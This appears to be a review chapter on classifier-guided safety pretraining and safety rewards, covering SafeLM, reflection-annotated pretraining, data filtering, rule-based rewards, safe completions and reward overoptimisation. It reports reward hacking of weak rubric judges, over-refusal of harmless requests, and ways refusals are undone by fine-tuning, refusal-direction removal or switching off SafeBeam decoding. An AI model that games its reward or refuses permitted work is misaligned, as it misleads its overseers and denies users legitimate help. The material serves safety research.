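Google used classifier scores in two large models without settling either question. The earlier was LaMDA, a dialogue model with 137 billion parameters. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the model on crowdworkers' ratings to write replies and to predict how safe, sensible, specific and interesting a reply was. They used it to score 2.5 million turns of dialogue from its pretraining data, kept about 800,000, and fine-tuned it on those.

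The scores also selected LaMDA's answers. The model wrote several candidate replies, and the system dropped those with a safety score below a threshold. It then ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Safety was therefore a yes-or-no condition, while the other three scores were graded. Because the scores were used to select both the training data and the final answers, the results for the finished system don't isolate the effect of the better training data.

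According to the *PaLM 2 Technical Report* (2023), Google added control tokens for toxicity to a small fraction of PaLM 2's pretraining text, based on scores from Perspective. With these tokens, Google could lower toxicity at generation without reducing the model's other abilities. But Google also measured the toxicity with Perspective, so this test is circular in the same way as Korbak's.

### A different treatment for each grade

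Maini and colleagues tested resistance to harmful requests directly. Their SafeLM has 1.7 billion parameters and learned from educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The classifier's harm score determined what they did with each page:

- **Score 0:** They kept the page as it was.
- **Scores 1 to 3:** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page in one of a dozen styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. The rewrite was supposed to keep the information, explain why the subject is sensitive, and contain no sentence that would be harmful on its own.
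- **Scores 4 and 5:** A language model turned the page into a dialogue in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant politely refuses, explains why, and sometimes suggests an alternative. Llama then turned these dialogues into educational articles, which the researchers call moral education.

The rewritten pages alone total over 100 billion tokens. In one example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation between a parent and a child. The parent explains what lynchings were and connects them to racism, which the original page did not. But the published part of the conversation leaves out the place, the year and the number of victims, so rewriting can also lose facts.

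### Attack success at each step

The main measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. Maini and colleagues took the requests from four public collections, including HarmBench and AdvBench. All the models had the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this tuning, even the model with ordinary pretraining fulfilled only 1.6% of the requests.

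The researchers then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Earlier studies had found that such training can undo a model's refusals, even though it has nothing to do with safety. The ordinary model's attack success rate rose from 1.6% to 38.8%. The table shows the rates after this fine-tuning and average accuracy on nine tests of general ability.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | General ability |
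|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| + moral education | 23.0% or 20.0% | 42.9% |
| + harm tags and special decoding | 8.3% | not given |

Removing every page with a score above 0 made the model five percentage points more likely to fulfil harmful requests. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any. The rise is small, and they report no repeated training runs for this comparison, so chance could explain some of it.

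The paper gives the rate after moral education as 23.0% in its charts and 20.0% in its text, a drop of 2.1 or 5.1 points. Either way, the drop is smaller than the 10.2 points for the rewritten pages and the 8.5 for the refusals, although the paper describes moral education as the step with the largest gain.

General ability hardly changed on average. Compared with the model trained on the raw data, the model trained on the mixture with moral education was less accurate on GSM8K (4.7% versus 7.0%) and on trivia questions (33.3% versus 35.2%).

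### Harm tags and SafeBeam

For the last row of the table, Maini and colleagues added a tag that marks potentially unsafe content. In pages that the classifier had flagged, they inserted the tag before each word with a probability of 5%, whereas conditional training puts a tag in front of each sentence. They never put it in safe pages. The model learns to predict the tag like any other token.

Let h be the probability, judging by the text so far, that the classifier flagged the page. A perfectly trained model would then predict the tag as the next token with a probability of about

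P(tag) = 0.05 × h

A tag probability of 0.03 would mean h is 0.6. So although the tags are binary, the model learns to produce a graded harm score at every point in a text.

The SafeBeam decoding method uses this score as the model generates text. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers, extends each with likely next tokens, and retains the most probable extended answers. SafeBeam first discards the half of the candidates with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most probable of the rest. Suppose four candidates, from most to least likely, have tag probabilities of 0.03, 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001. SafeBeam drops the two likeliest and continues with the other two.

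The rule compares candidates with one another and has no fixed limit. If all four had tag probabilities above 0.03, SafeBeam would still keep two of them.

However, comparing candidates also avoids a problem with the tags. A flagged page has a tag before about one word in twenty, so a long passage without tags is evidence that the page is safe. After 60 untagged words, a perfectly trained model would multiply the odds of a flagged page by 0.95^60, or 0.046. Wording that would otherwise suggest a 60% chance of harm would suggest only about 6%. A fixed threshold might miss the harmful wording, but the ranking would stay the same because every candidate follows the same untagged text.

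### How much of the gain comes from the decoding

Maini and colleagues report in their abstract that safety-pretrained models reduce attack success from 38.8% to 8.4%, but their results chart shows that this reduction requires SafeBeam.

| When tested | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
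| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining lowered the final rate by 15.8 points. Adding SafeBeam lowered it by another 14.7 points, almost half of the total reduction. If the correct rate without SafeBeam is 20.0%, SafeBeam's share of the reduction is 38%.

Those 14.7 points may not come from decoding alone. The 23.0% in this chart matches the figure for the mixture without tags, so the two columns may describe different models. The paper doesn't separately report results for a model trained with tags but decoded normally, which would show whether tags make a model safer even when decoding doesn't use them.

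The figures also weaken the claim that safety pretraining makes refusals durable. With ordinary decoding, attacks on the safety-pretrained model succeeded 0.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 23.0% after, a rise that Maini and colleagues describe as marginal. The model was still clearly safer than the one with ordinary pretraining.

Another experiment compared adding tags during pretraining with adding them only during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, attack success was about 8% with early tags and about 30% with late tags. But the model with late tags had ordinary pretraining, so it also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and moral education. It is fairer to compare each model with an untagged model trained on similar data. Late tags lowered attack success from 38.8% to about 30% in the ordinary model, a drop of about 9 points, while early tags and SafeBeam together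 lowered it from 23.0% to 8.3% in the safety-pretrained model, a drop of almost 15 points. Early tags probably do work better, but by less than the gap of about 22 points between the two tagged models. They also appeared in far more text, since instruction tuning is much shorter than pretraining.

The low attack success rate may be partly due to general caution. Maini and colleagues found that safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects, although they mention in their introduction a modest loss of helpfulness from excessive refusals. A later independent test, described below, found a considerable loss.

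### When to start

Safety pretraining originally changed the data from the first token. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point. Some of its researchers were also on Maini's team, and they used the same model size and datasets. Their models trained only on safe text for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, and for the rest on a mixture that included the rewritten, refusing and tagged text.

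With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting after 20% did best. Training on safe text throughout produced the least safe base model, which supports the earlier finding that simply removing harmful text can make a model less safe.

With SafeBeam, starting the tags immediately worked best in these tests. This makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model predicting the tag well, and an early start gives it the most practice. Sam and colleagues also trained simple linear classifiers on the models' internal activity and found that early tags made harmful and safe text easier to tell apart. But when the researchers optimised a string of characters against each model to make it comply, the models whose tags started at 20% and 60% resisted better under SafeBeam than the one whose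 tags started immediately.

A later start also means less safety text, so timing and quantity changed together. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety text did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing itself matters. An experiment with equal amounts of safety text at different times would be more conclusive.

Sam's models answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly when trained with rewritten text from the start and 6.0% when trained on safe text only, so the rewrites may have preserved facts that filtering removed. Maini's models showed no such benefit. Their accuracy was 34.6% with only score-0 pages and 33.0% with the rewritten pages added. Both scores are much higher than Sam's, so the two set-ups must have differed in some way that affects this test.

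### Adding reflections instead of rewriting

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) left harmful pages in the corpus and added short comments to them. They used the public version of Maini's classifier to find pages that scored 3 or more, which made up 5.5% of their 500 billion tokens. They then added an equal amount of randomly chosen harmless text, so that the model wouldn't associate the comments only with harm.

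Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model from Alibaba, read each selected page up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection there. The reflections averaged 53 tokens. Qwen followed a constitution with 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, dignity and harm, and cited the relevant ones. A special token before each reflection marks the change of speaker. The model being trained cannot use the reflection when predicting the rest of the page, so it learns to write reflections without learning that web pages contain them.

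The grade has a smaller role here than in SafeLM. The classifier only picks pages, using a single threshold, and the model never receives the score. The same special token later introduces the assistant's answers, so that instruction tuning connects the assistant with the speaker of the reflections.

The researchers compared five ways of pretraining:

- ordinary training on all the text
- filtering, which excludes pages with a score of 3 or more from the training loss
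- reflections throughout pretraining
- reflections only in the final stage of pretraining
- reflections throughout and again in the final stage

All five models then trained on the same 300,000 conversations, in which Qwen had written the answers according to the constitution.

### Ordinary, filtered and annotated models

ConstitutionEval, a test that Minder and colleagues built, has 678 questions with four possible actions each, only one of which follows the constitution. Guessing would therefore give 25%. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the scores were:

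| Pretraining | ConstitutionEval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26% |
| Filtered | 30% |
| Reflections in the final stage only | 28% |
| Reflections throughout | 37% |
| Reflections throughout and in the final stage | 36% |

Filtering did not hurt on this test and may have helped a little. With 678 questions, a four-point difference is about 1.6 standard errors if the two models' answers are independent, so the difference could be due to chance. This filter was also milder than Maini's, which removed everything above 0.

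The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens. They scored 55.2% on ConstitutionEval with ordinary pretraining and 66.7% with reflections throughout pretraining. The researchers also tested the models on dilemmas in which an AI system can choose a risky action, such as deceiving someone. The next table shows the improvement over ordinary pretraining, in percentage points, from using reflections throughout.

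| Measure | 1.7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| ConstitutionEval, all questions | 11 | 11.5 |
| ConstitutionEval, hard questions | about 6 | about 18 |
| Fewer risky choices in dilemmas | 2.2 | 18.2 |

The gains on the harder tests grew with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend, especially as the number of parameters and the amount of text changed together. On the dilemmas, early reflections improved results more than filtering or late reflections did.

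Minder and colleagues also inferred each large model's priorities from its choices and compared them with those implied by the constitution. For the two models with early reflections, the priorities matched on 75% and 65% of pairs of values. For the others, including the filtered model, they matched on 28–32%. Chance would give 50%, and none of these figures individually differs significantly from that, because the rankings contain only 16 values.

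These tests measure which option a model assigns the highest probability, not what it would do unprompted. The researchers chose this method because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely.

### Jailbreaks and later training

Reflections also made the models harder to jailbreak (trick into fulfilling harmful requests). Minder and colleagues used eight sets of attacks and generally counted an attack as successful if any of five answers was harmful. All the models with reflections resisted these attacks better than the ordinary and filtered models. In this test, late reflections worked slightly better than reflections spread throughout pretraining.

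However, the choice of answers used in instruction tuning affected attack success more than the pretraining method did. For the 3-billion-parameter model with early and late reflections, attack success was 12% after tuning on the answers written for the constitution, but 39% after tuning on ordinary answers to the same questions. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models, average attack success ranged from 13.9% to 19.4% with the constitution's answers and from 35.1% to 43.7% with ordinary ones.

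The benefits for values also depended on instruction tuning. Before tuning, the larger model with early reflections scored 52.1% on ConstitutionEval and the ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that chance could explain. After tuning, the gap widened to 11.5 points. Reflections in pretraining seem to prepare the model for later training that matches them, but have little visible effect by themselves.

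Minder and colleagues then continued training on 60,000 educational examples about chemistry. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model, and early reflections gave no clear protection. This challenges the argument for safety pretraining that safety learned early should survive later fine-tuning. However, the two studies used different methods and different fine-tuning data, so one doesn't refute the other. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples brought the rate back to about 2% for every model.

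Early reflections protected the models' values better than they protected refusals. After the chemistry training, the two models with early reflections scored lower than before on ConstitutionEval and the dilemmas but still had the best scores. The same happened when the researchers removed the part of the models' internal activity associated with refusing. Resistance to jailbreaks collapsed in every model, most of all in the models with reflections.

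This study used SafeLM as an outside comparison. SafeLM had a lower attack success rate than the small models with reflections, but it refused 33.2% of harmless requests that sounded sensitive, about twice their rate. When Minder and colleagues gave the SafeLM base model their own instruction tuning, refusals of harmless requests fell to 17.3% and its attack success rate rose. Part of SafeLM's apparent safety therefore came from refusing too much. The comparison is also uneven because SafeLM had trained on ten times as much text as the small models.

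### What a model knows and how it behaves

Filtering did little or nothing to make models behave less harmfully in these studies, but it can do more when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. If a model knows how to grow a pathogen but refuses to explain it, it is safe only until someone removes its refusals. If filtering kept the model from learning the method, it couldn't explain it even then.

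In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. Accuracy on questions about these subjects fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's accuracy above chance. The model's general abilities did not noticeably decline.

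In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of it, far more than models with safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering offers little protection if a model can search the web.

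This kind of filtering works best for specialised knowledge that appears on relatively few pages. A filter can't make a model incapable of insults or fraud, because both require only ordinary vocabulary and common sense. Maini's attack tests mix the two kinds of harm and measure whether a model agrees to help. A model trained only on score-0 pages could know somewhat less about harmful subjects and still agree more often.

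Pretraining text about AI can also affect a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data discussed AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced a model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. Removing discussions of AI also helped, but less, just as adding good examples changed behaviour more than removing bad ones in SafeLM. Instruction tuning weakened the effects but did not eliminate them.

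### Tagging, rewriting or removing

The right choice therefore depends on what a developer wants to prevent. Removing harmful text is the simplest of these methods and the only one that limits what a model knows. It suits weapons-related knowledge, where losing some harmless biology pages may be acceptable. There is little evidence that it makes a model refuse requests for insults or scams.

Rewriting gave the largest single improvement with ordinary decoding in Maini's experiment. It keeps most of the subject matter in the corpus and works however people run the model. But the model learns from another model's version of the facts. The rewriter can also leave things out, as it did with the lynching postcard, and an 8-billion-parameter model has to process every page.

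Tagging changes the text least and takes almost no extra work once the scores exist. Combined with SafeBeam, it produced the lowest attack success rate in the study. But this protection depends on SafeBeam, a decoding method that a company can enforce if it runs the model on its own servers. Anyone who downloads the model can switch to ordinary decoding. The tagged text also stays in the training data, so the model still learns its content.

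Reflections are a fourth option, and classifier errors do less damage with them than with removal. Minder and colleagues had a stronger model check the flagged pages, and most turned out to be much milder than their scores suggested. A filter would remove these pages, but a reflection leaves the page in the data and, if the page is harmless, adds only a harmless sentence or two.

### The labels or the synthetic text?

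These researchers did more than label text. In Maini's experiment, using the labels only to remove pages raised attack success by 5.0 points, to 43.8%. Attack success fell to 23.0% when the researchers also added billions of tokens of new text. Tags based on the labels, together with SafeBeam, then lowered it by up to another 14.7 points.

Maini and colleagues used the labels to choose which pages to rewrite and which to turn into refusals, but they didn't test whether that choice mattered. They did not train a model on rewrites of randomly chosen pages. They also didn't train one on the raw data with the refusals and moral education added, which would have shown whether removing the harmful originals was necessary. A developer could write refusals without a classifier by asking a language model for examples of harmful requests and good answers.

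Llama 3.1 8B wrote the new text, and Meta had already trained that model to refuse harmful requests. A model that learns from its writing can copy some of that behaviour, so part of SafeLM's improvement may have come from Llama's earlier safety training.

Minder and colleagues came closer to separating the two explanations. In tests with their small model, they either replaced the reflections with summaries of the same pages or wrote the reflections in the third person. Either change lowered ConstitutionEval scores almost to the level of ordinary pretraining. The classifier had selected the same pages in each case, so selection alone can't explain the benefit, and the content and voice of the reflections must have mattered.

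Models trained with reflections on only the harmful pages or only the harmless ones did worse than the model trained with reflections on a mixture of the two. This suggests that the choice of pages has some effect, but the models that did worse also had about half as many reflections. The study doesn't include a model with the full number of reflections on randomly chosen pages, which would show what the classifier contributes.

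Labelling took only a small part of the computing time. Scoring a pool of 1.15 trillion tokens took 579 GPU-hours. Writing the reflections for the 500 billion tokens that the researchers used took about 13,000 GPU-hours, and training the 3-billion-parameter model once took 6,300.

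## Do graded safety scores work as rewards?

A fixed corpus stays the same whatever scores a classifier gives it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text that the classifier scores, so if the classifier overrates some kind of answer, training steers the model towards it.

Suppose a classifier wrongly gives one in a thousand of a model's answers a reward of 1 and gives the rest 0.5. In a fixed corpus, this error would affect 0.1% of the labels. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the ideal policy weights each answer's original probability by exp(R / β), where R is the reward. This favors the overrated answers by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, so they make up 96% of what the trained model writes. The same applies to any scorer, including a lie detector.

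### Rule-Based Rewards

A single safety score can't capture everything a developer wants from an answer. A chatbot should refuse some requests briefly, respond with sympathy to someone who mentions self-harm, and answer harmless questions that sound dangerous. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI split these requirements into 21 statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user's request" and "contains disallowed content".

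A language model acts as the grader. For each statement, it reads the request and the answer and replies yes or no, and the probability it assigns to "yes" becomes the label. The labels can overlap, since an answer can apologise, refuse and insult the user all at once. The reward for an answer c to a prompt p is

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + w_1 φ_1(p, c) + … + w_N φ_N(p, c)

Here R_helpful comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and each φ is one of the grader's probabilities. The sum multiplies each probability by a weight w for its importance, as a penalty for harms of different severity should. Constitutional AI, an earlier method from Anthropic, uses AI judgements to train a reward model, whereas this method puts them directly into the reward.

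Five of the φ values are probabilities for whole classes of answer, from "ideal" to "disallowed". To calculate them, the software multiplies the probabilities of the relevant statements and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The sum has between 18 and 23 terms, depending on whether the model should refuse, refuse gently or comply.

To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts, including an ideal one and several with known faults. They then minimised

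loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse answer) − R_total(better answer))

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers also labelled 518 answers by hand, but they used these to improve the grader's prompts, not to fit the weights.

They did not publish the fitted weights, but they also tested a simpler version with weights that they set by hand for the five classes. Suppose someone asks how to build a bomb. Answer A is a one-sentence apology and refusal, while answer B refuses with a lecture about the user's morals. The grader might give these probabilities:

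| Class | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Acceptable, with faults of style | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Unacceptable, but nothing disallowed | −1/3 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Illogical | −1/3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Disallowed content | −1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.90** | **−0.19** |

If the helpfulness model gives A 0.2 and B 0.9, the totals are 1.10 and 0.71. The short refusal scores higher, but only by 0.39, so the loss is 0.61. A slightly stronger preference for the lecture would reverse the order. These weights were too small in practice. With them, only 2.9% of answers to requests that the model should refuse had the ideal style, compared with 67.5% when the researchers made the weights ten times larger and 76.7% with fitted weights.

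### Safety and over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4. One had only helpfulness training, one also learned from human safety labels, and one used the rule-based reward. Researchers who knew the policy judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
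|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based reward removed more than half of the disallowed answers and hardly increased refusals. The model trained on human safety labels was safer but refused about 15% of harmless requests, including one for the best way to steal a base in baseball.

The paper describes the safety of these two models as comparable, but this understates the difference between them. On 790 real user requests that a filter had flagged as unsafe, the grader found disallowed content in 4.0% of the rule-based model's answers and 0.2% of the other model's. The grader also supplied the rewards, so it isn't an independent judge, but Meta's Llama Guard 2 found a similar pattern, with 4.8% and 1.2%. A developer who cares far more about dangerous answers than about needless refusals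 might prefer the human labels.

In the first attempt with human labels, training exploited a gap in the reward model. Only a third of the data for requests that the model should answer included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The trained model got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test. Although safety labels made up just 1% of the reward model's data, the researchers had to add bad refusals by hand to get the usable version in the table.

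The rule-based reward can correct a flaw like this without new human labels. In smaller models, adding it to the overcautious reward model reduced needless refusals by about 16 percentage points. But it needs a capable grader. On the hand-labelled answers, the largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time, while the smallest was correct 44% of the time. With the smallest grader, the combined reward ranked a faulty answer above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on harmless requests, compared with 1.5% with the largest. Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe as those trained with larger ones, but refused more often.

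### Safe completions

OpenAI's earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse, so their decisions depended too much on its wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a request for details about igniting a firework composition from a distance when it was phrased as a technical problem, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

For GPT-5, OpenAI graded the answer instead. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward as

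r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one something in between, and a fully compliant answer 1. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer alternative.

Multiplying the scores keeps a very helpful answer from making up for being dangerous. Some invented scores for a request about explosives show how this works, along with its limits:

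| Answer | h | s | h × s | h + s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| General explanation with safety advice | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| The same, with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1.6 |

If the safety and helpfulness scores were added, full instructions would get almost as high a reward as a bare refusal. Multiplying the scores gives full instructions a reward of zero. But a refusal with a helpfulness score of zero would also get zero, so the formula rewards refusing more than complying only if good refusals get a helpfulness score above zero.

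The last row shows a drawback of grading safety. The borderline detail lowers the safety score but raises helpfulness by more, so training would favour including it. A yes-or-no safety score would prevent this trade-off, but it would also penalise a small slip as heavily as full instructions, so training would not favour the milder violation.

### Safe completions compared with refusals

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but those two models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT, with four answers to each.

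In the controlled experiment, safe completions were safer on dual-use requests, which can have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. On openly malicious requests, safety was similar, though slightly worse for requests about crime and other illicit acts. The safe answers to malicious requests were over a point more helpful on a scale from 1 to 4. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3 did, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones.

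Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour.

| | Refusal version | Safe-completion version | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The unsafe answers were also less severe. On 620 requests related to biological weapons, an automated grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. This share can also fall when a model gives more mildly unsafe answers, even if it gives just as many severe ones. The human ratings help address this problem because they cover all answers, not just unsafe ones. The share that reviewers rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower with safe completions in the controlled experiment, and half as high for GPT-5 as for o3.

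These results favour the whole method, but they don't show how much the graded safety score contributes. The safe-completion version was also trained on different example answers before reinforcement learning, and its reward gave credit for indirect help. Comparing it with a version that used the same examples and helpfulness score, but a yes-or-no safety score, would isolate the effect of grading.

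### When a higher score means a worse answer

Training too hard against an imperfect scorer eventually makes answers worse, an effect called overoptimisation. Measuring it would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers against a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

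The simplest way to optimise for a proxy score is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a question, such as "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score.

| Answers sampled | Subject of the chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
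| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The model had already found the right answer after ten attempts. Further sampling only produced wrong answers that the proxy scored higher. The gold model isn't perfect either, since it scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer.

Averaged over many questions, the gold score follows a smooth curve. Let d be the optimised model's distance from the original, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted curves are

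best-of-n: R = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

In both formulas, α reflects how quickly real quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly overoptimisation offsets that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the earlier scale or penalty.) For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α / (2β), with a value of α² / (4β). For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

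If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n gold score peaks at 1.25, when d = 2.5. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1) / n, so reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples per question. Halving β would double both the distance and the score at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

### Why the true score falls

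Random errors in the scorer can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the expected true gain is this share of the apparent gain:

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true score, 80% of the apparent gain is real. More optimisation would still improve the answers, but by less than the rise in the proxy score.

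The true score falls only if the scorer's errors get worse as the answers become more unusual. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the scorer's training data, the scorer learns to reward length. The model then learns to write answers far longer than any in that data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues consider this kind of error the main reason for the decline. They had seen optimised models write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

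Larger scorers delayed the decline. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same regardless of scorer size, while β fell steadily as the scorers grew. The early improvement was therefore about as fast with a small scorer as with a large one, but it ended sooner with the small one. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size barely beat guessing. Using four times as many different comparisons clearly helped, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not.

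The size of the model being trained mattered less than one might expect. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same distance, and the gaps between their proxy and gold scores were similar. The researchers warn that a much more capable model might deliberately manipulate the scorer, which their models could not do.

The experiment also does not account for differences between the gold model and real people. OpenAI's two studies do not provide a comparable curve for safety rewards. Their independent human ratings show that training improved the models, but not whether it continued past the point where they performed best.

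### Rubric rewards in 2026

Many developers now use rubrics as rewards for questions without a single correct answer. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A language model checks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. The method resembles OpenAI's rule-based reward, but each prompt has its own criteria and the judgements are usually yes-or-no.

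In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the share that three frontier models all rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
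|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training, most of the weak judge's new credits were undeserved. Between steps 200 and 450, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its improvement on HealthBench, a separate medical test, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

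In 36% of the mistakes, the judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29%, it accepted a related idea instead of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions.

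However, a better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the three frontier models preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

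Mahmoud and colleagues suggest one reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Even the safety criteria mostly checked for disclaimers, which a model can add to any answer. OpenAI's rules cover many more faults, such as judgemental language and disallowed content, but a model could still learn faults that nobody thought to list.

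### Better scorers and ensembles

The most direct remedy is a stronger scorer, as the results with GPT-OSS-120B show, but it takes more compute to run on every answer. A developer can also retrain the scorer on the model's latest answers, so that those answers don't become too different from the scorer's training data. The fitted curve for reinforcement learning implies that splitting a total distance d into k stages, with a new scorer for each, would raise the final gold score by β d log k. Gao and colleagues derived this from simplified assumptions and did not test it.

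An ensemble combines several reward models, and a cautious version uses the lowest of their scores as the reward. If three reward models give an answer 0.9, 0.85 and 0.3, the average is 0.68 but the lowest score is 0.3, so an answer that only two of them overrate still gets a low reward. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles among the common remedies for overoptimisation. Its own approach is to repair the rubric before training.

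An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. The two rubric judges made each type of error in nearly the same proportions, so combining judges of this kind might help less than one would expect from the number of judges. Running several scorers on every answer also multiplies the compute needed for scoring.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper way to vary the reward. At each training step, they ignored a random part of the rubric so that the model could not rely on any one criterion as a shortcut. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. The table shows Claude's average score in percent over the last third of training.

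| Model size | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 37.8 |

Dropping half the criteria helped in five of six cases, but it only slowed overoptimisation. On the science questions, the 8B model's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

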